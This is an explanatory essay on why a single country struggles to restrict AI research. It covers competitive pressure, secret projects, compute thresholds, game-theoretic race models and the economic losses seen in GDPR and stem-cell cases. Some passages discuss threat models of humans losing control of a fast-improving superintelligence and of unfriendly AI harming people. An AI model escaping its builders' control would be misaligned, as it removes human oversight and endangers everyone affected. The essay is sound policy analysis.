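# Why one country struggles to restrict AI research: competitive pressure and the problem of secret projects

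## The two arguments against restricting AI research in one country

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) deals with how people use it, such as how a bank scores borrowers or how an employer sifts job applications. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to also limit the building of AI systems, or the research behind them, because they think sufficiently capable systems could do catastrophic harm. Such a limit is called a development restriction. If one country adopts it without a matching commitment from its rivals, it is a unilateral restriction.

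Critics expect a unilateral restriction to fail for two main reasons. First, the country would lose economic and military advantage to countries that continue the research. Second, small groups inside the country could continue in secret, because AI research leaves few physical traces.

The worry about losing an advantage to a rival is much older than the rivalry with China, but in American politics it is now usually about China. Lawfare quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer as saying that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". His Republican colleague Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, said the way to win was to out-innovate China and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes the common belief as "if we slow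 down, China won't" and dismisses it as a misunderstanding of both countries.

### Vinge, Joy and Bostrom

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave an early and blunt version of this argument in *Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that machines of greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that no law would stop them. He thought work would continue even if every government were terrified of the outcome, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

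Vinge reasoned the same way about safety features. Rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This is a judgement about human competitiveness, for which Vinge gave no cases or numbers. The argument also doesn't address how long a ban might delay development, which matters a great deal if the delay is useful.

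Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. In a 2000 essay for the magazine *Wired*, he called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) because they are too dangerous to pursue. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, without preconditions. The country reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so it was safer not to create them. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed.

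Joy conceded that AI would be harder to restrict, because the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, and because checking compliance would require unprecedented monitoring, online and in laboratories, with a real loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

In a 2002 survey of risks to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. His argument applies to a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Much of the dispute is about whether AI meets that last condition.

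Bostrom also asked how much leakage a ban can tolerate. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer works even if some people cheat, because the damage depends on the total released. With a self-replicating machine, a single breach could end humanity. Anyone who says that a ban on AI would "not work" therefore needs to explain which case AI resembles. Bostrom preferred to influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. At the time, he thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was worth having early, despite its dangers, because it could help with the other risks.

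### McGinnis's case, premise by premise

The two arguments come together in a short essay by a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, wrote against Joy's relinquishment and against bans on battlefield robots. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. States gain a military advantage from AI, so they are unlikely to give it up alone.
2. A global ban would escape that problem, but nobody could verify it.
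3. One reason is that AI research needs so little equipment that it "can be done in a garage".
4. For the same reason, a country would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents.

He supported the military premise with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He added that an American withdrawal from AI would give "rogue nations" more reason to pursue it, and that the whole world would lose, since he regarded the United States as the main supplier of international peace and security. A reader can doubt that view of American power and still accept the military premise, which requires only that governments believe AI will help them win wars.

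McGinnis argued that a ban on AI research would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear weapons, which Iran and North Korea had already shown is difficult to enforce against a determined state. A bomb depends on relatively few technologies and takes resources that most groups other than states lack. Strong AI, by which he meant machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, could be reached by many routes, some still undiscovered, and institutions no richer than colleges were doing AI research. He also doubted that Joy's oath would work. He expected many scientists to refuse it because they disagreed with Joy's forecasts, governments to stop their own scientists from keeping it, and industry to pay people to break it. Even scientists who took it sincerely could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

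The domestic conclusion relies heavily on the claim that AI research can be done in a garage. McGinnis footnotes his claims about bombs but gives no source for this one, and he limits his conclusion to "current levels of technology", which in 2010 predated today's very large models. The word "research" is also broad, covering everything from an idea on paper to building a finished system, and what a small group can do across that range has to be measured. McGinnis also expects cheating because AI inventions are lucrative in far more fields than nuclear ones. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence that cheating would stay secret than it looks, because someone who breaks the law for profit eventually has to sell something, and customers may talk about it.

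McGinnis proposed public money for "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to harm people, instead of a ban. He did not think the government knew enough to write requirements for such a system, or even to define the goal clearly enough for a prize. He therefore proposed a programme modelled on the National Institutes of Health, the American funder of medical research, in which panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advance AI and have suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If friendly systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help guard against unfriendly ones.

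He admitted that this was no guarantee. The plan depends on the safe projects staying ahead. Because the grants would fund progress in AI as well as safeguards, they might also speed up the race that worried Joy.

### The same difficulties, a different verdict

Five years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) covered much of the same ground in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks). They agreed with much of what the critics said. Regulation would have to be global, because a single country outside it might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Limits in one country might even give others a reason to hurry. There was no clear line between ordinary and dangerous AI, and rules would achieve little if the researchers bound by them thought the fears were overblown.

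They were not convinced by the argument about secrecy, however. They cited McGinnis among those who think AGI is far easier to hide than a nuclear programme, but replied that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They also reported the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that chip factories would make good targets for regulation because they are few, expensive and impossible to develop in secret.

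They were "generally supportive of regulation" but unsure what form would work best. They supported it because many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally, and because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They disagree with McGinnis more about values and alternatives than about facts. He saw rivalry between states as a fixed condition that dooms regulation, while they thought regulation should prevent that rivalry. They did not consider relinquishment viable, noting that no general, multi-use technology comparable to AGI had ever been permanently given up. Their support for regulation also does not amount to support for one country acting alone.

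*Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, summarises a similar disagreement. Kaushal and Nolan (2015) warned that rules on AGI development would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them. Scherer (2015) thought regulation could still be effective, because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI research. If Scherer is right, small private projects are becoming less important.

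### Why the two arguments need separate answers

Writers often run the competitive argument and the detection argument together, as McGinnis did, but either can hold without the other.

The competitive argument and the detection argument can each hold without the other. Suppose that advanced AI could come only from a few enormous data centres, and that a government closed every one on its soil. Nobody there could break the ban in secret, but the country would still fall behind rivals that kept their data centres open. Now suppose that every government sincerely wanted a ban and enforced it as well as it could, but that an ordinary computer was enough to build a dangerous system. Some secret projects would still escape detection, even though no state was trying to overtake another.

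The two problems therefore need different remedies. A treaty between the United States and China might settle their rivalry but leave a secret laboratory in Nevada undetected. Officials might find that laboratory through a register of powerful chips, though this might do nothing to slow AI research in China.

The two arguments interact. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the economist James Miller that the ease of running a secret programme could lead most nations to violate a treaty even if keeping it was in all their interests. In that case, poor detection makes rivalry worse. But taken to extremes, the two arguments also weaken each other. If someone working in a garage could match the best AI in the world, no country could hold an advantage for long, and a country would lose little by giving one up. A large and lasting national advantage suggests that it depends on something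 scarce. That could be know-how, which is easy to hide, but if it is machinery and electricity, inspectors have something to look for.

The competitive argument has two versions. Schumer worries that a country that stops AI research becomes weaker, while Vinge worries that stopping is futile because the technology arrives anyway. A restriction could weaken a country and still delay the technology. Suppose the leading country stopped, and its nearest follower needed two years to reach the same point. Those two years are the leader's *lead*. The world would gain roughly that much time to work on safety, but the leader would lose its advantage. Whether a government should ever accept this trade-off depends on how it values the possible outcomes, which models from game theory can help analyze.

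### Restricting development and regulating use

Neither argument has much force against ordinary rules on how people use AI. Koonin (2026) begins *Regulating AI Development* by distinguishing such rules from rules on development. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate AI in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, and notes that they already do. He thinks development is different because it happens all over the world and no single jurisdiction can limit what capabilities exist. He complains that people who talk of "regulating AI" as one project use the fact that governments can regulate use to make regulating development look feasible too.

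A country can protect its job applicants with a rule against biased hiring software, whatever other countries do, and its regulators can inspect the employers. But a rule against building a dangerous AI system protects nobody if someone builds one in another country and its effects cross the border.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which Koonin mentions, fall between these cases. They impose transparency and safety duties on AI developers, but these duties are far less restrictive than a ban on building AI.

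Koonin separates the two arguments more carefully than McGinnis did. Under "self-interest" he argues that states honour agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and defect otherwise, with climate treaties as his main example. Under "verification" he updates the garage example. "A bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory", he writes, and a credit card and a cloud account are enough to get started. As a third obstacle, he adds that doctors, farmers and many others who benefit from AI would press any government to lift a restriction.

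Koonin's case on verification is the weakest of the three. He says that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier development, but he also lists its concentration in a small number of private companies as a legitimate reason for public concern. Both may be true of AI work in general, but the concentration matters more to a government that wants to restrict only the most capable systems. Koonin also wants the United States to require its leading laboratories to keep records of capabilities and safety tests for a government body to examine, which assumes that the government can find those laboratories.

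### What training a model involves

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a developer physically needs, so a few technical terms are unavoidable.

A modern AI model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights* (or parameters). Training sets their values. In the main phase of training a language model, a computer has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of pieces. Further training shapes how the model answers questions and carries out tasks. The finished weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy and, with suitable hardware, run. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called *open-weight*, and no later law can reliably remove every copy from circulation.

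*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run a model. They count the total in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations on numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP for each weight and each piece of text. Koonin's example of a model that an outsider could not tell from a weather forecast has 70 billion weights. Trained on ten trillion pieces of text, it would take:

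6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Analysts often measure a computing cluster in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them would need about four months for this model. That many chips would not fit in a bedroom, but a customer could rent them. A *compute threshold* is the amount of compute, or the cluster size, above which a rule applies.

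The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given date, together with the few developers and countries that build them. The frontier moves, and the compute needed to match any capability already reached falls as researchers find more efficient methods, a trend called *algorithmic progress*. A compute threshold that catches every dangerous project this year may therefore miss some in a few years, when the same result takes a smaller cluster.

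## When restraint by one country pays: the choice as a game

Whether a lower risk of disaster is worth losing an advantage depends partly on what a country's rivals do, and they face the same choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, can help work out what a government has to believe for racing or restraint to make sense, but it can't predict what governments will do about AI.

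### A worked example

In a simple game, two countries each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. The scores are in arbitrary units and leave out disasters at first. If both restrain, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 4, since they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0.

Now add a disaster, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system, which costs each country L no matter who caused it. It cannot happen if both restrain. It has a 15% chance if one races and a 20% chance if both do. A country's expected payoffs are then:

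| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 0 − 0.15L |
| Race | 10 − 0.15L | 4 − 0.20L |

If the rival restrains, restraint is the better reply when:

6 > 10 − 0.15L, so L > 4/0.15 ≈ 27

If the rival races, restraint is the better reply when:

−0.15L > 4 − 0.20L, so L > 4/0.05 = 80

The threshold at which restraint pays is three times as high against a racing rival, because the rival already creates most of the danger. Restraint then lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 15%.

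For scale, racing alone beats falling behind by 10 points. So a government that answers restraint with restraint must think a disaster at least 2.7 times as bad as losing the race. To restrain while its rival races, it must think a disaster at least eight times as bad. Three values of L produce three different games:

| | L = 10 | L = 40 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
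| Race while the rival restrains | 8.5 | 4 | −5 |
| Restrain while the rival races | −1.5 | −6 | −15 |
| Both race | 2 | −4 | −16 |

At L = 10 the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 6 if both restrained. A promise to restrain is worth little because each country gains by breaking it.

At L = 40, the two countries are in an *assurance game*, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each prefers to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Each country's choice therefore depends on how far it trusts the other. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains is above (4 − 0.05L)/(0.10L),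 which is 50% at L = 40 and 17% at L = 60.

At L = 100, a country does better to restrain its research even if its rival races. Its expected payoff is still −15, but racing too would be worse.

### What people are disagreeing about

Much of the policy dispute is about L and the probabilities, even when people argue as if it were about China's character. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes an advocate of racing who holds that "winner takes all, and there is no pause button". Someone who believes that and thinks a disaster unlikely is in the left-hand column of the table. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of what it builds is further to the right, and could want the opposite policy while agreeing with the first person on every step of the logic.

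If both chances of disaster were half as large, the thresholds would double to 53 and 160. How much danger each racer adds matters just as much as the total. Suppose one racing country creates a 5% chance of disaster and a second raises it to 20%. The thresholds then swap, and at L = 40 each country wants to do the opposite of its rival, as in the game of chicken. If a second racer adds no danger, a country never gains by holding back while its rival races, however bad the disaster. Anyone who recommends unilateral restriction should therefore estimate how much the danger falls when one country stops and the other continues.

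When one country restricts its AI research, the risk might fall a lot if the other country relaxes and takes more care, but hardly at all if that country builds the same system a year later.

Agreeing on L is also harder than it looks, because states may not consider extinction much worse than defeat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, it goes ahead. In the worked example, this government has an L of about 10. It would match another country's restraint only if racing alone carried more than a 40% chance of disaster.

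The payoffs for winning and losing are also debatable. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that AGI will not give any country a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, the country that falls behind would be poorer and weaker but not at its rival's mercy. If the loser gets 3 instead of 0 and the winner 7 instead of 10, the thresholds drop to about 7 and 20. At L = 10, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any change in the estimated danger.

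### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

In the example, a country either races or doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each team, which could be a company or a country, choose how careful to be as it tries to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s, that AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

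When μ is large, skill mostly decides the winner and cutting corners gains a team little. As μ approaches 0, corner-cutting alone decides the winner, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Start with n teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Suppose all teams choose the same s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. On the other side, it was going to win 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss balance:

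(s × e)/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

When this is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls as skill matters more.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its gap, Δ, over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival has to take large risks to stay ahead.

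In the remaining case each team knows only its own skill, and weaker teams cut more corners to make up for their weakness. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's skill known | Only own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
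| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the risk in this model is always lowest when teams know nobody's skill, not even their own. This is hard to reconcile with the usual advice that rivals should be more open with each other. The other patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's skill than to know only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

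Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that drops out, but their model can be used to work out whether dropping out pays. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)*, which uses the same model to study prize-sharing among firms, supplies the formula for a team's expected payoff. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, three countries that don't know their own or each other's skill each choose a safety level of 2/3 and expect a payoff of 0.44. If one withdraws for good, the other two choose full safety, and the country that left gains by leaving because it gets 0.5 from a rival's safe success. At e = 1, its withdrawal still cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 50%, but it gets nothing from a rival's success, whereas staying was worth 0.11. A government that hostile to its rivals may therefore see no point in a restriction, even one that makes the world safer.

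### Whether a large enough disaster deters a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below a half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

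Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and in an assurance game if the loss is larger. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so mutual caution is stable for any c above 2.

But no value of c makes it worthwhile for a country to hold back when its rival accelerates, because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption about cost among those that later work could change.

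Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a much gloomier model on a similar assumption. Two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy its AGI first. The first to deploy gives up I and, if its system is safe, gains V. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D, whichever of them deployed it. D therefore cancels out when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival go first.

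Suppose that I is 1, D is 20, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and the country that goes second gets nothing if all goes well. A country then prefers to go first if V exceeds 2, but it expects a net gain only if V exceeds 22. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries rush to deploy even though the one that deploys first expects a net loss. If D rises to 40, the upper limit rises to 42 while the lower limit stays at 2, so a worse disaster widens the range in which the countries act against their own interests.

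Tan adds a "saviour premium". If a government thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, fear of disaster gives it a reason to go first, worth 0.1 × D. Tan cites several leaders of AI companies who argue this way.

The result holds only if waiting does not improve safety, but Tan also assumes that a system becomes safer the longer its builder works on it. If one country's withdrawal lets its rival take another year, the rival's system is more likely to be safe, and D no longer cancels. In the worked example, the extra time lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. Tan's argument is more convincing for the last weeks of a close race than for a restriction adopted years earlier.

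The way a model defines payoffs can by itself determine whether restraint pays. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone is bound to lose by that measure, which has no term for disaster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzed several versions of the game and found that adding shared, accumulating risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

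### When one country is ahead

The models above mostly treat the rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each country either races, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. The harm from a disaster, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, C can exceed 1, so a disaster can be far worse than a rival's victory.

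Their formulas give the value of C above which a country should pause. These are the results if the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | always pause | 1.4 |
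| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The leader has much more reason to pause alone than the laggard does. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever happens while the laggard races to catch up, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". At C = 5, the laggard responds to the leader's pause by pausing too ("Safe Harmony"). Equal rivals are in an assurance game at C = 5 ("Trust") and race each other at C = 1 ("Preemption"). Doubling the uncertainty about feasibility also favors restraint, lowering the point at which equal rivals should pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

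A country that "pauses" in this game can still win. In the case above, a leader that pauses while its rival races comes first 62% of the time. Pausing here means careful development by a country with time to spare. A real moratorium would give the laggard far better odds and raise the leader's threshold, so the result supports restraint by a leading country less than it seems to.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, though they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. They also argue that governments are coming to see C as larger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. More importantly,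 a government can worry more about disaster and also want the prize more. Tan notes that competition between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were raising the alarm.

### Timing, repetition and who the players are

In most of these models, both countries choose at once. The order of moves would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, since the second country races whatever the first does, but it matters a great deal in an assurance game. At L = 40, if one country restrains first, visibly and credibly, its rival gets 6 by restraining and 4 by racing. The rival therefore restrains, and both get 6. A country can gain by restraining first even where it would lose if its rival never followed.

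This only works if the rival sees the danger in the same way. If the rival's L is 10, it races for the payoff of 8.5, and the country that moved first gets −6. That country would also want to be able to reverse its restriction quickly.

Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier, because a country that notices a rival racing can punish it by racing in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is different, since its arrival ends the game. In their repeated version, both countries gain something from ordinary AI progress in each round until then. If AGI seems remote, cooperation can last provided that two cautious countries gain more per round than two accelerating ones. As AGI comes closer, those gains matter less and the threat of losing them weakens, so an agreement would be under most strain when it mattered most.

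Han and co-authors took another approach in *To regulate or not (2019)* and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives (2020)*. They simulate a population of developers, some who always take precautions and some who never do, and track which strategy comes to dominate. In each round, two developers split a market in proportion to their speed, and careful developers pay for their precautions. If the market is worth 6, precautions cost 1 and careless developers are twice as fast, two careful developers earn 2 each and two careless ones earn 3 each. When a careless developer faces a careful one, the careless one earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. So until a disaster happens, carelessness pays better, even if everyone is careless. Restraint has to come from the risk of disaster or from penalties. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous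 Settings (2020)* applies the same game to unequal developers who interact through networks.

These developers are closer to companies than to states, which raises a doubt about every two-country model, because governments don't decide how fast AI develops in the way the models suppose. Roussel and colleagues concede that American politicians also want to win the next election, and that more countries could join the race, which they expect would leave less room for a pause. Abraham and colleagues add that the country in second place might have the advantage if it can copy what the leader paid to discover.

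Researchers have also revisited the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. Abraham and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. It would be risky to conclude from the 2013 model alone that secrecy is safer, because teams in that model can only adjust their precautions, while countries in an assurance game need to see each other's restraint before they can match it.

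### Whether belief in a race creates it

Some critics think countries race partly because they believe a race is under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter "The most dangerous fiction: the rhetoric and reality of the AI race". The assurance game shows how a false belief could start a race. At L = 40, a country that thinks its rival is more likely than not to race should race as well. The rival sees this and races too, which seems to confirm the first country's belief. If both had expected restraint, neither would have raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, beliefs about the rival don't affect the choice, because racing is better whatever the rival does.

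Some evidence suggests that the two countries are pursuing different goals in AI. Abraham and colleagues cite reports that the United States may be focusing on frontier models while China puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy.

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the race is real, and try to show that the premises used to justify racing make it self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would then have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Good security would not solve the problem. If China could steal the research, the United States would gain no lead, and if it couldn't, China would have a stronger motive to use force.

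Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers for a country that gets past that one. A system able to overwhelm every other military would probably have to improve very fast, which is when its builders are most likely to lose control of it. Whoever controlled it would also hold the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes this an assurance game. Because mutual restraint would be so much better for both, each could hold back without being certain that the other was complying.

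A decisive advantage makes mutual racing more dangerous, but it also makes racing alone more tempting, so Katzke and Futerman's premise can be used against their argument. If the lone racer's payoff in the worked example were 20, L would have to exceed 93, not 27, before a country would match the other's restraint. Their argument holds only if the three dangers grow faster than the prize. That is plausible for war and loss of control, but they deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is.

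Defenders of racing also have evidence that a Chinese competitor exists. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government intends, but an American official would find it hard to ignore.

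One country will struggle to undo a belief about AGI, even a mistaken one. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that privately concludes that the race isn't real still has to deal with a rival that believes it is. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which countries guess at each other's capabilities. Miles Brundage disagrees because competition is already pushing companies to cut corners on safety and security.

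## What a country loses economically by restricting AI alone

The worked example in the previous section gave a country 0 points if it held back while its rival raced. The size of the real loss is partly an economic question. Economists have some evidence on it, mostly from a privacy law, a month-long ban on a chatbot, and older American limits on stem-cell funding and encryption exports. Little of it comes from limits on building AI.

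Critics of unilateral restriction expect four kinds of economic loss. Developers and investors may leave, foreign companies may withhold products, small firms may struggle with the cost of compliance, and workers may go without useful tools. A rule against building AI and a rule against using it cause these losses to different degrees:

| Loss | Rule against building AI | Rule against using or selling AI |
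|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors leave | Likely, because they can build abroad and still sell to the country | Less likely, because the rule covers local sales wherever the developer is based |
| Foreign products arrive late or never | Only if the country also bars foreign models built in breach of its rule | Likely |
| Small firms pay for compliance | Little, if the rule has a high compute threshold | Likely, if the rule covers ordinary products |
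| Users lose productivity | Little at first, as long as they can buy foreign AI | Immediate |

If a country forbids training any model above a compute threshold but lets people use any model, its banks can still rent models from abroad, while its AI companies have to move that training abroad or stop it. If the country instead forbids banks from using chatbots, the banks lose a tool and the AI companies lose one group of customers.

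### Investors and researchers who leave

Economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, more closely than most digital rules. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and covers anyone who handles EU residents' data, so a company can't escape it by moving its head office outside the EU.

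Investors seem to have pulled back from European ventures after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman gave early evidence of this in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), and later published a fuller version in the journal *Marketing Science*. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, they used startup funding data from Crunchbase and VentureXpert to compare EU ventures with ventures in the United States and the rest of the world. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports that European ventures did worse than the comparison groups after the rollout, in both the number of deals and the money raised. Newer ventures, data-related ventures and those selling to consumers suffered most. The law had much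 less effect between its adoption and its rollout.

The size of the fall is less certain. A press release from the study's funder, carried by PR Newswire, reported a 26.1% drop in monthly EU deals and a 33.8% drop in the average amount per deal, which together would cut total investment by about half. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that the published version found a 36% fall.

All these figures are also relative to other countries. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the EU loses one deal, but the gap between the EU and the US widens by two. The studies may therefore overstate what Europe lost in absolute terms. But the gap is the right measure for someone who worries about falling behind a rival.

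Europe may also have lost some expertise along with the money. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that after the GDPR, American investors were less likely to lead a group of investors in a European venture or to fund one alone. The lead investor usually evaluates the venture and organises its financing, and another investor's money alone does not easily replace that work.

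The GDPR mostly regulates how companies use data, and it still discouraged investors. A ban on frontier training would affect far fewer companies, but it would stop their main activity rather than just make it more expensive. Those companies also attract a large share of AI investment.

Stem-cell research is a closer comparison, because the United States limited the research itself. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed, though private and state funding remained legal. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American research in the following years was 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The gap then narrowed, although the federal limits stayed in force until 2009.

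Researchers at elite American universities, and those who worked with partners abroad, drove the recovery. Some scientists did emigrate. Roger Pedersen, for example, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in 2001. But Furman and colleagues measured publications, so we can't tell from their figures how many people left or returned.

The case suggests that a country can restrict research without losing the field for good, but also that the restriction may not stop the research. Scientists recovered by finding other funding and other collaborators. A true ban on AI development would rule out other funding, while a limit on public funding alone would hardly affect frontier AI, since private companies pay for most of it.

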